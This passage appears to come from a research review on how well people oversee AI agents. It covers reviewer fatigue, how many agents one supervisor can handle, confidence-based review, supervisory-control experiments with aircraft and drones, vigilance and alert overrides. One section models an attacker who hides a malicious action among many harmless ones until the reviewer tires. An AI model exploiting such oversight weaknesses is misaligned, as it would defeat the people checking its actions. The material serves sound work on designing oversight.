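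| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, asking the person about everything was less safe than asking about roughly two thirds of the actions. The percentages are a poor guide for ordinary work, though. Turan deliberately chose hard cases, including disguised deletion commands, so two thirds of these actions were dangerous. With an agent whose actions are mostly harmless, the safest share to ask about would presumably be much lower.

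An attacker can exploit the same fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones and waiting for the reviewer to tire. In the simulation, when the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, the reviewer had done about 44 reviews after 50 harmless actions, and the attack succeeded 40% of the time. When the guard escalated only 26%, the attack's success rate stayed at zero until there were about 100 harmless actions. But with 250 harmless actions, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time under either policy.

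Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, that the labels are one person's judgment, and that no human reviewed anything. The assumed decline also looks steep. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a measured curve for radiologists reading mammograms, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. That is about 0.12 percentage points per reading, compared with 2 points per review in Turan's model once tiredness begins. If a supervisor tired like a radiologist, extra checks would keep helping for much longer. But Turan's model assumes that a fresh reviewer misses nothing, while the radiologists missed 22% of cases even when fresh. Neither curve comes from people reviewing agents, so measured detection rates for permission prompts are better evidence of how well people do that.

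Any detection rate for risky actions also depends on somebody's view of which actions are risky. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions while playing three different reviewers. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' κ, was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the "cautious" one called only 45 safe. Real reviewers may agree more or less than these did.

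### How many agents one person can supervise

A supervisor has limited time for review, even if she never tires. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states this limit as an inequality. If V results need review in some period and each takes L minutes to review properly, then V × L must not exceed C, the reviewer's available minutes. Thirty reports at five minutes each need 150 minutes, so a person with an hour can review 12 of them properly or spend two minutes on each. The paper cites evidence from patent offices that when promotions gave examiners fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

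Robotics researchers approached the same limit by asking how many machines one person can run. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number the fan-out. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably while nobody attends to it, and the interaction effort, which is roughly how long the person needs to get it going again:

fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) / interaction effort

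If an agent works alone for 30 minutes and then needs 6 minutes of attention, one person can in principle run (30 + 6) / 6 = 6 such agents. She would have no spare time, and if two agents finished together, one would have to wait.

Interrupting her more often lowers the fan-out if each interruption takes just as long. If the agent needs the same 6 minutes of her time after every 6 minutes of work, the fan-out is (6 + 6) / 6 = 2. A prompt in the middle of a task may be quicker to answer than a full review, however. If the agent stops every 5 minutes for a one-minute question, the fan-out is (5 + 1) / 1 = 6 again, because the formula leaves out any burden from the extra interruptions themselves.

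Six one-minute checks usually take more of a supervisor's time than one six-minute review, because before each one she has to remember what the agent was doing. *Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, divides interaction time into choosing which robot to attend to, recovering its context, working out what to do and giving the command. Suppose an agent works for 30 minutes in total and recovering its context takes one minute each time. With a single review at the end, the fan-out, or number of such agents one person can supervise, is (30 + 7) / 7 = 5.3. With a one-minute check after every 5 minutes of work, it is (5 + 2) / 2 = 3.5. The supervisor spends six minutes thinking about the work in both cases, but with frequent checks she also spends six minutes recovering context instead of one.

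Olsen and Wood tested the formula in 2004 with people who steered simulated robots through mazes to find targets. Some paid participants didn't try very hard in the first trials, so the researchers organized races with cash prizes. Each person had 18 robots. On average, 1.46 were active at once when the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.94 when they could bounce off obstacles, and 5.11 when they could plan a path around them. The formula implied nearly the same interaction effort for all three types, as it should, because the controls were identical.

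Making the robots faster reduced the fan-out. When the robots that bounced off obstacles moved five times as fast, the number active at once fell from 4.44 to 1.62, because they got stuck and needed attention sooner. The same would happen with a faster AI agent. If it finishes the 30-minute job in 10 minutes and still needs a 6-minute review, the fan-out drops from 6 to 2.7. Its supervisor can still review ten jobs an hour, because each review takes her six minutes. Once she is busy all the time, a faster agent doesn't increase the amount of reviewed work.

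Fan-out measures how many machines a person can keep busy, not how many she can supervise well. Olsen and Goodrich noticed this problem in their own measure. A robot speeding toward its target can also be heading into a dead end, and it appears to be doing fine until it stops. An agent with a silent defect likewise looks as if it can safely be neglected for another hour. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, add that the formula assumes ideal conditions and ignores false alarms, which take up attention without improving the work. Fan-out also affects itself, because as it rises, the person has more to keep track of and each interaction takes longer.

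Better tools can reduce the effort of supervising agents. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes an interface that helps programmers who run several coding agents at once to plan the work, log it and decide which agent to look at next. In a controlled study of 16 people, those using the interface ran more agents at a time, completed more tasks and spent less effort keeping track of the agents. But some felt they knew the code less well, which could make the agents' work harder to judge.

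### Choosing which results to review

The models so far mostly treat tasks as alike. But a supervisor with time to review only thirty of a hundred results would rather review the thirty most likely to be wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measure how well that works. They tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and its confidence in that verdict. Verdicts with confidence below a threshold would go to a clinician, and the rest would stand without review.

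The reliability of the agent and the clinicians together is

R = a × (share accepted) + h × (share reviewed)

where a is the accuracy of the verdicts accepted without review and h is the success rate of human review. The researchers chose each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. To qualify at a target of 76%, a system had to have the lower end of its 95% confidence bound above 76%.

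GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, which is 96 fewer cases per 1,000 for a clinician to read. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better separated right verdicts from wrong ones. Given one of each, it was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% for guessing. By the formula above, unreviewed verdicts were about 84% accurate for Sonnet 5 and 78% for GPT-5.4.

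An agent whose confidence better predicts its errors can still need more review. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better, yet Qwen needed review of 61.9% of cases and MiniMax only 33.9%. When an agent uses only a few confidence levels, the supervisor has few review thresholds to choose from, and the closest workable one for Qwen was much stricter than necessary. Gemini 3.1 Pro used just five levels and qualified only if the supervisor reviewed every case. Chatrath and colleagues therefore warn against comparing systems at a single target.

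Stated confidence was a fairly weak guide for all 16 systems. A target of 76% is barely above what the better agents achieved alone, and to reach a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to a person. The agent is then mostly preparing drafts for clinicians to check, which may still be useful but saves them much less time.

The researchers also assumed that human review succeeds 90% of the time, but no clinician reviewed any of these cases. The true figure could easily be lower, because the cases that confuse an agent may be hard for people too, and a reviewer with a long queue may start to behave like Turan's. Chatrath and colleagues calculate that review had to succeed at least 67.7% of the time for Sonnet 5 to qualify, and at least 80.5% for GPT-5.4. If clinicians were right in three out of four reviews, Sonnet 5 would still qualify but GPT-5.4 would not.

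## Laboratory experiments on supervising aircraft, drones and other machines

Most of these calculations assume a figure for how well a person notices a machine's errors. Researchers in supervisory control have tried to measure this by putting people in charge of simulated aircraft, drones and power plants and then making something go wrong. In some of these experiments, having a person approve each important action helped, but people also approved many actions they should have stopped.

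### Ten levels of automation

In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles at MIT, published a ten-level scale of how much a machine decides for itself. Researchers still use it. The table paraphrases the version in Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, an experiment with simulated drones, and adds rough equivalents for the expenses task.

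| Level | What the machine does | In the expenses task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The manager does the accounts herself |
| 2 | Lists all the options | A program lists every payee |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | It shows the two J. Meyers |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends one of them |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | The agent asks before it pays |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The agent will pay in ten minutes unless she objects |
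| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The agent pays and sends a summary |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request | The agent pays and keeps a trace she can open |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it decides to | The agent pays and mentions only what it rates as unusual |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | The agent pays and she cannot intervene |

Aviation researchers such as Billings call level 5 management by consent, because the machine acts only when a person approves. Level 6 is management by exception, in which the machine acts unless a person vetoes. Permission prompts and plan approval are forms of consent. Checking a final result can also be a form of consent if nothing takes effect until the supervisor accepts it, as when a programmer reviews a code change before adding it to the product. If the agent has already acted, for example by sending money, the same check belongs at level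 7.

The scale describes a single decision better than a whole machine. Cummings and Mitchell describe drone control as nested loops. The innermost keeps the aircraft in the air, the next steers it along its route, and the outer one manages the mission and its weapons. A drone may fly itself at level 10 and still require a person's approval before it fires. Similarly, an agent can read receipts without approval but stop for approval before each payment.

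### Consent and exception with up to four drones

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared consent, exception and manual control in 2002. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a 2010 review for the US Army by Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, describes the experiment. Participants hunted for targets with one, two or four simulated drones, helped by an automated aid that was either perfectly reliable or right 95% of the time. Consent gave the best mission efficiency, measured as targets destroyed per missile fired, and the best drone survival.

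The researchers also measured situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley defines as noticing what is going on, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Situation awareness was highest under consent, lower under manual control and lowest under exception. Adding drones reduced it in all three conditions, most of all under manual control.

However, when the aid was 95% reliable, people reported a higher workload under consent than under exception because they double-checked what it proposed. That extra work is also what a supervisor is there to do.

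A 2004 follow-up by Ruff and colleagues did not replicate the main result. The consent version of the aid proposed new routes and target identifications, while the exception version carried them out after a set time. Performance was not significantly better with the consent version, but participants hardly used the aid in either version, so the comparison was weak. Under greater time pressure, workload ratings rose with the exception version and stayed about level with the consent version, although the researchers had expected the exception version to ease workload. Perhaps the countdown itself adds pressure, since the person has to judge each action before time runs out.

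Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment complicates the picture further. They trained 12 people for up to two hours to supervise four drones that had to hit targets at set times. Each person had one of four kinds of help:

- a table of deadlines and arrival times
- the same information on a colored timeline
- the timeline plus warnings of busy periods and suggestions for moving a deadline
- the timeline plus automatic arming and firing, with up to 30 seconds for a veto

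Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. The kind of help made no significant difference with 7 events, but with 13, the people who received warnings and suggestions did significantly worse than everyone else. They kept asking for later deadlines, which added to their work and distracted them from what the drones were doing. The display also marked bottlenecks 15 minutes away as prominently as those 5 minutes away, though the distant ones were much less likely to happen. Under stress, people treated them all as equally likely.

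This third kind of help belongs at level 4, because the aid only made suggestions about the schedule and people still armed and fired the weapons themselves. Cummings and Mitchell compare it to management by consent, which would make their result contradict Ruff's. Their result is better evidence about warnings than about management by consent. An agent that lists twelve possible problems without saying how likely each one is could distract its supervisor in much the same way.

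The people working by exception understood the current situation slightly better than the others, perhaps because they had less to do. But they let the drones destroy some targets that commanders had removed from the list by chat message. Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias, which means failing to look for evidence against what a computer proposes. The evidence for this is thin, because people with the plain table also hit more wrong targets than the two middle groups, the differences were not statistically significant, and there were only eight such errors in the whole experiment. Their advice is still sensible. They would avoid working by exception where a wrong action would have severe consequences, as with weapons, and consider it for reconnaissance.

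One overloaded participant concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to watch all four, took nearly five minutes to notice that one was circling, and missed six targets. A supervisor with too many agents might similarly do better to pause some of them than to check them all badly.

### Why people approve the wrong thing

When Olson and Sarter surveyed airline pilots in 1998, most preferred management by consent under normal circumstances, where the automation acts only if the pilot approves, because it gave them more control. They preferred management by exception, where the automation acts unless the pilot objects, when they were short of time, had a lot to do, or faced a task that was very complex or not very critical. Preferring to be asked doesn't guarantee good answers, and Olson and Sarter went on to test how well pilots answered.

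Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the instructions had incompatible goals, while in others the instructions were sound but the aircraft's automation proposed an unsuitable way to carry them out. Pilots often failed to notice the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They were particularly poor at noticing unsuitable implementations, which they missed most often when the automation did more than they expected.

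Olson and Sarter blame both poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. To judge a proposal, a person has to compare it with something, such as their own prediction. A pilot who expects the aircraft to descend and sees that it will descend may not notice that it will also change speed. The office manager has the same problem if she approves "pay the March claims" and the agent also replaces an employee's saved bank details. The part she expected is correct, so she has no reason to look for another.

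Other aviation experiments measured how much pilots miss, although they did not test consent. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini cite an experiment by Muthard and Wickens (2002) in which pilots detected only about 30% of the changes that should have made them revise a flight plan. In a study by Mumaw and colleagues (2001), pilots noticed 1 of 32 unexpected changes in the mode of an automated system, or about 3%. These pilots were trained and knew their instruments, so an office manager probably would not do much better with an agent she started using last month.

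How much people rely on a machine also depends on when they see its answer. In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), participants looked for targets with the help of an automated detector. Those who saw the detector's answer together with the scene relied on it too much, while those who had to decide first tended to stick with their own decision, even when the detector's was better. Deciding first therefore reduces overreliance, but probably leads to more false alarms. That seems a good trade-off for the payments to employees. The manager could write down who should receive money, and roughly how much, before she opens the agent's list. She would then notice an unexpected €640, and might also notice a payment to the wrong Meyer, because she has already thought about which one she means.

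Requiring a person's consent can also help by keeping them occupied. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots had to track, monitor and attack targets at the same time, and automation helped only with the attacks. Pilots responded faster on the separate monitoring task when the automation found and identified the target but left them to release the weapon than when it handled the whole attack. Giving the final approval may therefore make a person more alert to other problems, even if they catch few errors in the approval itself.

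### When the automation fails

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why a supervisor may be least able to help when help is most needed. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Those remaining tasks are often the hard ones, such as handling an unusual fault, and people now face them without the practice that the easy tasks used to provide. An office manager who stops reconciling expenses may no longer be able to spot a missing hotel refund after a year.

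People who have been watching a machine are slow or clumsy at taking over when it fails, which human factors researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, demonstrated it with a navigation task that an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human experts) carried out to varying degrees. When the system failed, people with lower situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. People who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris think the main cause was the change from actively working out answers to passively receiving them.

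By 2013 there were enough such experiments to combine. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a pattern they had found in a meta-analysis (a statistical summary) of 18 experiments. More automation improves performance while it works but worsens performance when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall.

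The effect sizes in the meta-analysis are averages of Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings. τ would be 1 if performance rose with every step up in automation, −1 if it fell with every step up, and 0 if there were no consistent direction.

| What the experimenters measured | Experiments | Average τ as automation increased |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
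| Performance when it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in routine work is the best supported of these results. The loss of awareness only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the fall in workload narrowly missed it. Some individual experiments also contradicted the averages. For example, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) found that both awareness and workload were higher with more automation. Because τ uses only rankings, a designer cannot use it to work out how much performance at failure she would give up for a given gain in routine work.

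The meta-analysis also examined where the harm begins. Automation can gather information, analyze it, choose an action or carry one out. In six experiments that compared automation that analyzes information with automation that chooses an action, the average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This suggests letting the machine gather and analyze information but leaving the choice to a person. The −0.90 is less reliable than it looks, though, because it seems to come from only two of the six experiments.

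A permission prompt doesn't satisfy this rule, because the agent has already chosen the payee and the manager only accepts or refuses. Showing her both payees named J. Meyers and asking her to pick one would satisfy it. She would have to think about the question, and the agent would lose very little time.

Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students, so it is unclear whether the same thing happens to experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. With more automation, the crews had greater situation awareness and handled faults no worse. Jamieson and Skraaning had argued earlier that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that laboratory tasks therefore can't be used to predict performance in a power plant.

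Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment hadn't tested their claim. A valve in the plant failed, but the automation that guided crews through procedures kept working throughout. An aid that helps people manage faults may well improve fault handling as long as the aid itself works. They also objected that the awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew what the readings were. The crews' own ratings fit the lumberjack effect. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in performance.

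In this exchange, the reply makes the stronger argument about the experiment, but it doesn't establish that the lumberjack effect holds for experts. Wickens and colleagues themselves say the question is still open for complex work.

Drivers of partially automated cars also supervise a machine, keeping watch while the car steers and controls its own speed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe mixed findings from earlier research. Some experiments found that partial automation leaves drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Several found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on, but this result was also inconsistent across studies.

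### Delegating with a playbook

Management by consent and management by exception both fix in advance how much the machine decides. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) propose letting the person change this from task to task, giving the machine only a goal for one task and detailed instructions for another. This approach is called a playbook, after the set of plays that a sports team rehearses. A captain can call a play without telling each player where to run, because the players already know it and can adjust it to the situation.

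This works only if the person and the machine share a model of the task that divides large tasks into smaller ones. The person can then delegate at any level of that model. She can name a goal and let the machine fill in all the steps, or set limits and specify some of the steps herself. Miller and Parasuraman therefore treat a level of automation as a pattern of roles and permissions for particular tasks, rather than one setting for the whole machine.

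In the expenses example, "monthly reimbursement" could be a play with four parts: collecting the claims, matching them, calculating what the firm owes and paying it. The manager calls the play by name each month. She might add that the agent must subtract refunds and ask whenever two payees have similar names. With plan approval, the agent writes a new plan each time and she has to check it, whereas a playbook lets her do most of that work once.

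*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) describes three experiments with RoboFlag, a game in which simulated robots try to capture an opponent's flag. Participants supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opposing robots. They could call automated plays, steer robots by hand from point to point, or do both. Performance improved when both options were available.

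Squire and colleagues (2006) used the same game to study switching. According to Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, people responded several seconds more slowly after switching between tasks, or between attack and defense. But missions were shorter when people could choose between a fixed sequence of automated actions and steering by hand. In other RoboFlag experiments, people who could only call plays had more trouble when they had fewer robots than usual against an equally strong opponent. The option to take over by hand seems to be an important part of a playbook's design.

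The evidence for playbooks is encouraging but narrow. Much of it comes from one game, and some of the researchers who tested the idea also developed it. The game rewards speed and coordination, so people could score better without noticing more of the robots' mistakes.

### How far the results apply to language-model agents

The pilots' failures probably carry over best to AI agents, because their causes are at least as common there. An agent based on a language model can reach the same goal by different steps on different days, so a supervisor has more trouble knowing what to expect from it than from a flight computer. This variation is also a problem for playbooks. A robot in RoboFlag runs the same routine each time someone calls a play, whereas an agent may interpret "monthly reimbursement" slightly differently from one month to the next.

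People supervising machines also tend to have more independent evidence about the world than people supervising AI agents. An altimeter shows a pilot how high the aircraft is, whatever the autopilot is trying to do, and people in the drone experiments could see the drones on a map. An agent's supervisor often has only the agent's own account. She can get more independent evidence from the bank's list of pending payments, but somebody has to build that check into the handoff.

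The lumberjack figures apply less well to AI agents. In those experiments, failure mostly meant that the automation stopped and a person immediately had to do its job by hand. When an agent stops, the office manager usually has time to think and can often restart it. Her bigger worry is an agent that finishes but gets the work wrong. An experiment by Manzey and colleagues (2008), which Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini also report, is closer to that situation. Its automated aid for finding faults occasionally gave a wrong diagnosis, and about half of the participants followed it.

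The experiments may make supervision look easier than it is, because pilots have years of training and most people who supervise agents have almost none. On the other hand, a pilot in a descent can't put off a decision. Much of the difficulty with consent came from this time pressure, which an office manager can usually avoid unless she is running several agents at once or has forty prompts to answer.

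The timing of an interruption probably matters when supervising both machines and AI agents. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini recommend interrupting people after they finish evaluating one thing and before they start planning the next, except in emergencies. An agent could hold back a routine question until its supervisor has finished reviewing another agent's work. Few drone researchers had to consider the timing of interruptions over a whole working day, since sessions like Cummings and Mitchell's lasted half an hour.

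A veto is also less useful to a supervisor who isn't at the screen. Participants in the exception experiments sat in front of the display the whole time, and some still let the wrong action through. An agent may work for hours while its supervisor is in meetings. If it announces a payment and waits ten minutes for a veto, her silence may only mean that she hasn't seen the message.

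## Laboratory experiments on rare faults and fading attention

As agents improve, a supervisor who does stay at the screen has to look through more correct work to find each mistake, and people are poor at finding things that rarely appear. Most of the evidence for this comes from studies using radar screens, X-ray images and simulated cockpits.

### Long watches

According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the British Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1943 why its radar operators were missing German submarines. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. The test lasted more than two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive that long without making mistakes. Detection declined markedly within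 the first 30 minutes of a watch, according to *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*. Researchers have found this decline many times and call it the vigilance decrement.

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argued that watching for rare signals drains attention because it is hard mental work, not because it is boring. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* calls this the predominant explanation and contrasts it with mind wandering.

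Researchers also disagree about what declines. Fraulini et al. (2017) defend the view that watchers become less able to tell signals from everything else. They were replying to Thomson et al. (2016), who argued that this loss of sensitivity may be only one of several causes. Another possibility is that people become less willing to report anything. The cause matters in practice because a reluctant supervisor might respond to a reminder of what is at stake, while one who can no longer pick out signals probably needs a break.

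In most laboratory tests of vigilance, 2% to 5% of events are signals, and Grier et al. (2003) note that the share may be even lower in real jobs. People have trouble with signals this rare even when they aren't tired.

### Errors that hardly ever appear

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search for targets in images somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. When half of the images contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% of the images contained one, they missed 30%, an increase known as the prevalence effect.

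In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff objected that many of these misses were slips of the finger. They had 20 young adults look for a tool among pictures of toys, birds, fruit and clothing, 1,400 times in about 80 minutes. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Images containing a tool | Tools missed without corrections | Tools missed with corrections |
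|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People had got so used to pressing "absent" that they sometimes pressed it before realizing they had seen a tool. With the correction key, rarity no longer had a statistically significant effect, although groups of ten are too small to rule out a modest one. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) later found that people often missed some kinds of rare target even when they could correct themselves.

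Fleck and Mitroff also doubted that the effect mattered in radiology. Radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, whereas participants in their experiment spent less than 3 seconds on each image, and an earlier laboratory study of radiologists had found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the question in a working clinic. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. About 1% of the cases the radiologists saw in that period had cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, so that half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were obvious enough for all six to find.

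The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the later session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and had no other patients to deal with. Evans and colleagues reply, fairly, that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, but this doesn't address distraction.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's response bias shifted toward reporting nothing by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not consistently change. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The figure of 1.8 is probably too high, because smaller studies reported larger effects and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

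The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there, which strengthens the habit of answering that way. Caruso and colleagues therefore warn that laboratory figures may overstate the problem in jobs without immediate feedback. An office manager rarely finds out whether an approval was right, which might protect her somewhat, unless she assumes it was right because nobody complained.

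People also seem to adjust to how rare each kind of target is. Mitroff and Biggs studied players of a mobile game, Airport Scanner, who looked for 78 illegal items in luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If most of an agent's mistakes are taxi rides filed in the wrong category, its supervisor may get good at finding those and still miss a rarer mistake, such as a payment to the wrong J. Meyer.

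In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search online for a T among Ls and asked them after a quarter of the searches what they had been thinking about. Mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect in most of the analyses. People whose minds had wandered also took longer to answer that there was no target, so a supervisor who spends a long time on a review may have been distracted.

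### What gets through in 1,000 checks

Suppose a supervisor makes 1,000 checks and 1% of the items contain an error, so there are 10 errors to find. The radiologists' two sets of results give an idea of what to expect:

| She performs like the radiologists when | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms (of 990) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the cases had cancer | 8.8 | 1.2 | 267 |
| About 1% of the cases had cancer | 7 | 3 | 198 |

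If her firm had measured her detection rate in a test where half of the items were wrong, it would expect her to miss about one error, when she would actually miss three. False alarms fall as misses rise, as expected from a change in response bias. But d′, the measure of sensitivity, also drops from about 1.8 to 1.4 in these figures, so something besides response bias probably differed between the clinic and the laboratory. The number of false alarms is a poor guide to checking agents, since radiologists readily call healthy patients back for another look.

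A more reliable agent is still safer overall. In Fleck and Mitroff's group without corrections, people missed 19% of targets at 10% prevalence and 31% at 2%. At those rates, people making 1,000 checks would miss 19 of 100 errors in the first case and about 6 of 20 in the second. Making the agent five times as reliable cuts the errors that get through by about two thirds, compared with four fifths if the miss rate stayed the same.

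The same arithmetic is a reason to doubt detection rates from experiments with agents, because researchers have to plant many errors to get enough data. In Zhou's checkpoint experiment, for example, every run counted in the results contained a planted error. People in such studies have good reason to be suspicious, and they would probably catch fewer errors at work.

### Machines that behave the same way every time

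Rarity alone doesn't explain all the misses. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer a simulated flight by hand and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored for malfunctions and sometimes failed to detect one. Each person completed four 30-minute sessions. For some, the automation's reliability stayed low or stayed high throughout, and for others it switched between low and high every 10 minutes.

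After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues call this complacency. Some people in the constant group had automation that was consistently unreliable, so the comparison is better evidence about the effect of constant reliability than of high reliability. Changes in reliability may have kept the other group alert. Similarly, Dissanayake and colleagues found hints that a visible failure briefly makes people check more closely.

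When monitoring was their only job, people were very good at noticing failures, whether or not the system's reliability varied. This may be the most useful result for a supervisor, who is more likely to notice an agent's mistake if she isn't answering email or running three other agents at the same time.

A missed failure doesn't prove complacency, which implies looking less often than one should, because someone with three tasks has to look away from each of them some of the time. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often an ideal operator would look at each task, and this ideal was the same however reliable the automation was. In earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently by this measure, so at least part of the shortfall in monitoring seems real. Mind wandering may not be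 the cause, because *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that it did not depend on the automation's reliability, though only 16 people took part.

### Warnings that people override

Software can also watch for the rare problem and warn the person. Hospital prescribing systems have long done this by alerting doctors to dangerous drug combinations. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 such alerts in one Saudi hospital in 2020. Doctors overrode 6,551 of them, or 92.2%.

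Overriding a warning doesn't always mean ignoring it. The reasons doctors gave most often were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%) as recommended. Some surely did, but others may have just picked the most convenient option on the menu.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* checked whether prescribers were justified in overriding alerts. It covers 24,849 alerts in American primary care practices whose system filtered out many unimportant warnings. Doctors and other prescribers accepted 40% of the alerts. The researchers examined 496 overrides by the 62 people who overrode most often and judged 68% appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk of problems such as dangerously low blood pressure. An override rate alone is therefore a poor measure of oversight. So is an approval rate for permission prompts, because a perfect supervisor would approve 95% of an agent's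 requests if 95% were fine.

Clinicians overrode 60% of the filtered system's warnings, compared with 92% at the Saudi hospital, which fits the idea that people pay more attention to fewer, better-chosen warnings. But the two studies come from different countries and different kinds of care, so the filter may explain little of the gap. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how overriding becomes a habit that leads clinicians to miss the alerts that matter. The study looks for allergy warnings that a system could drop because the patient has already tolerated the drug.

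Permission prompts probably deserve even less attention on average than drug alerts. A drug alert appears because a rule has flagged a possible danger in a particular prescription, whereas an agent may ask for permission just because an action is of a certain type, such as editing a file.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

One remedy is to have people do the automated task themselves for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in a similar flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions. All groups noticed few of the automation's failures during their first 40 minutes with it. In the middle of the second session, some people took over the automated task for 10 minutes. Afterwards they detected significantly more failures than people who had never taken over. The remedy worked equally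 well whether everyone took a turn or only those who were monitoring badly. The office manager could do the same by reconciling a few claims herself each month, which would also keep her in practice.

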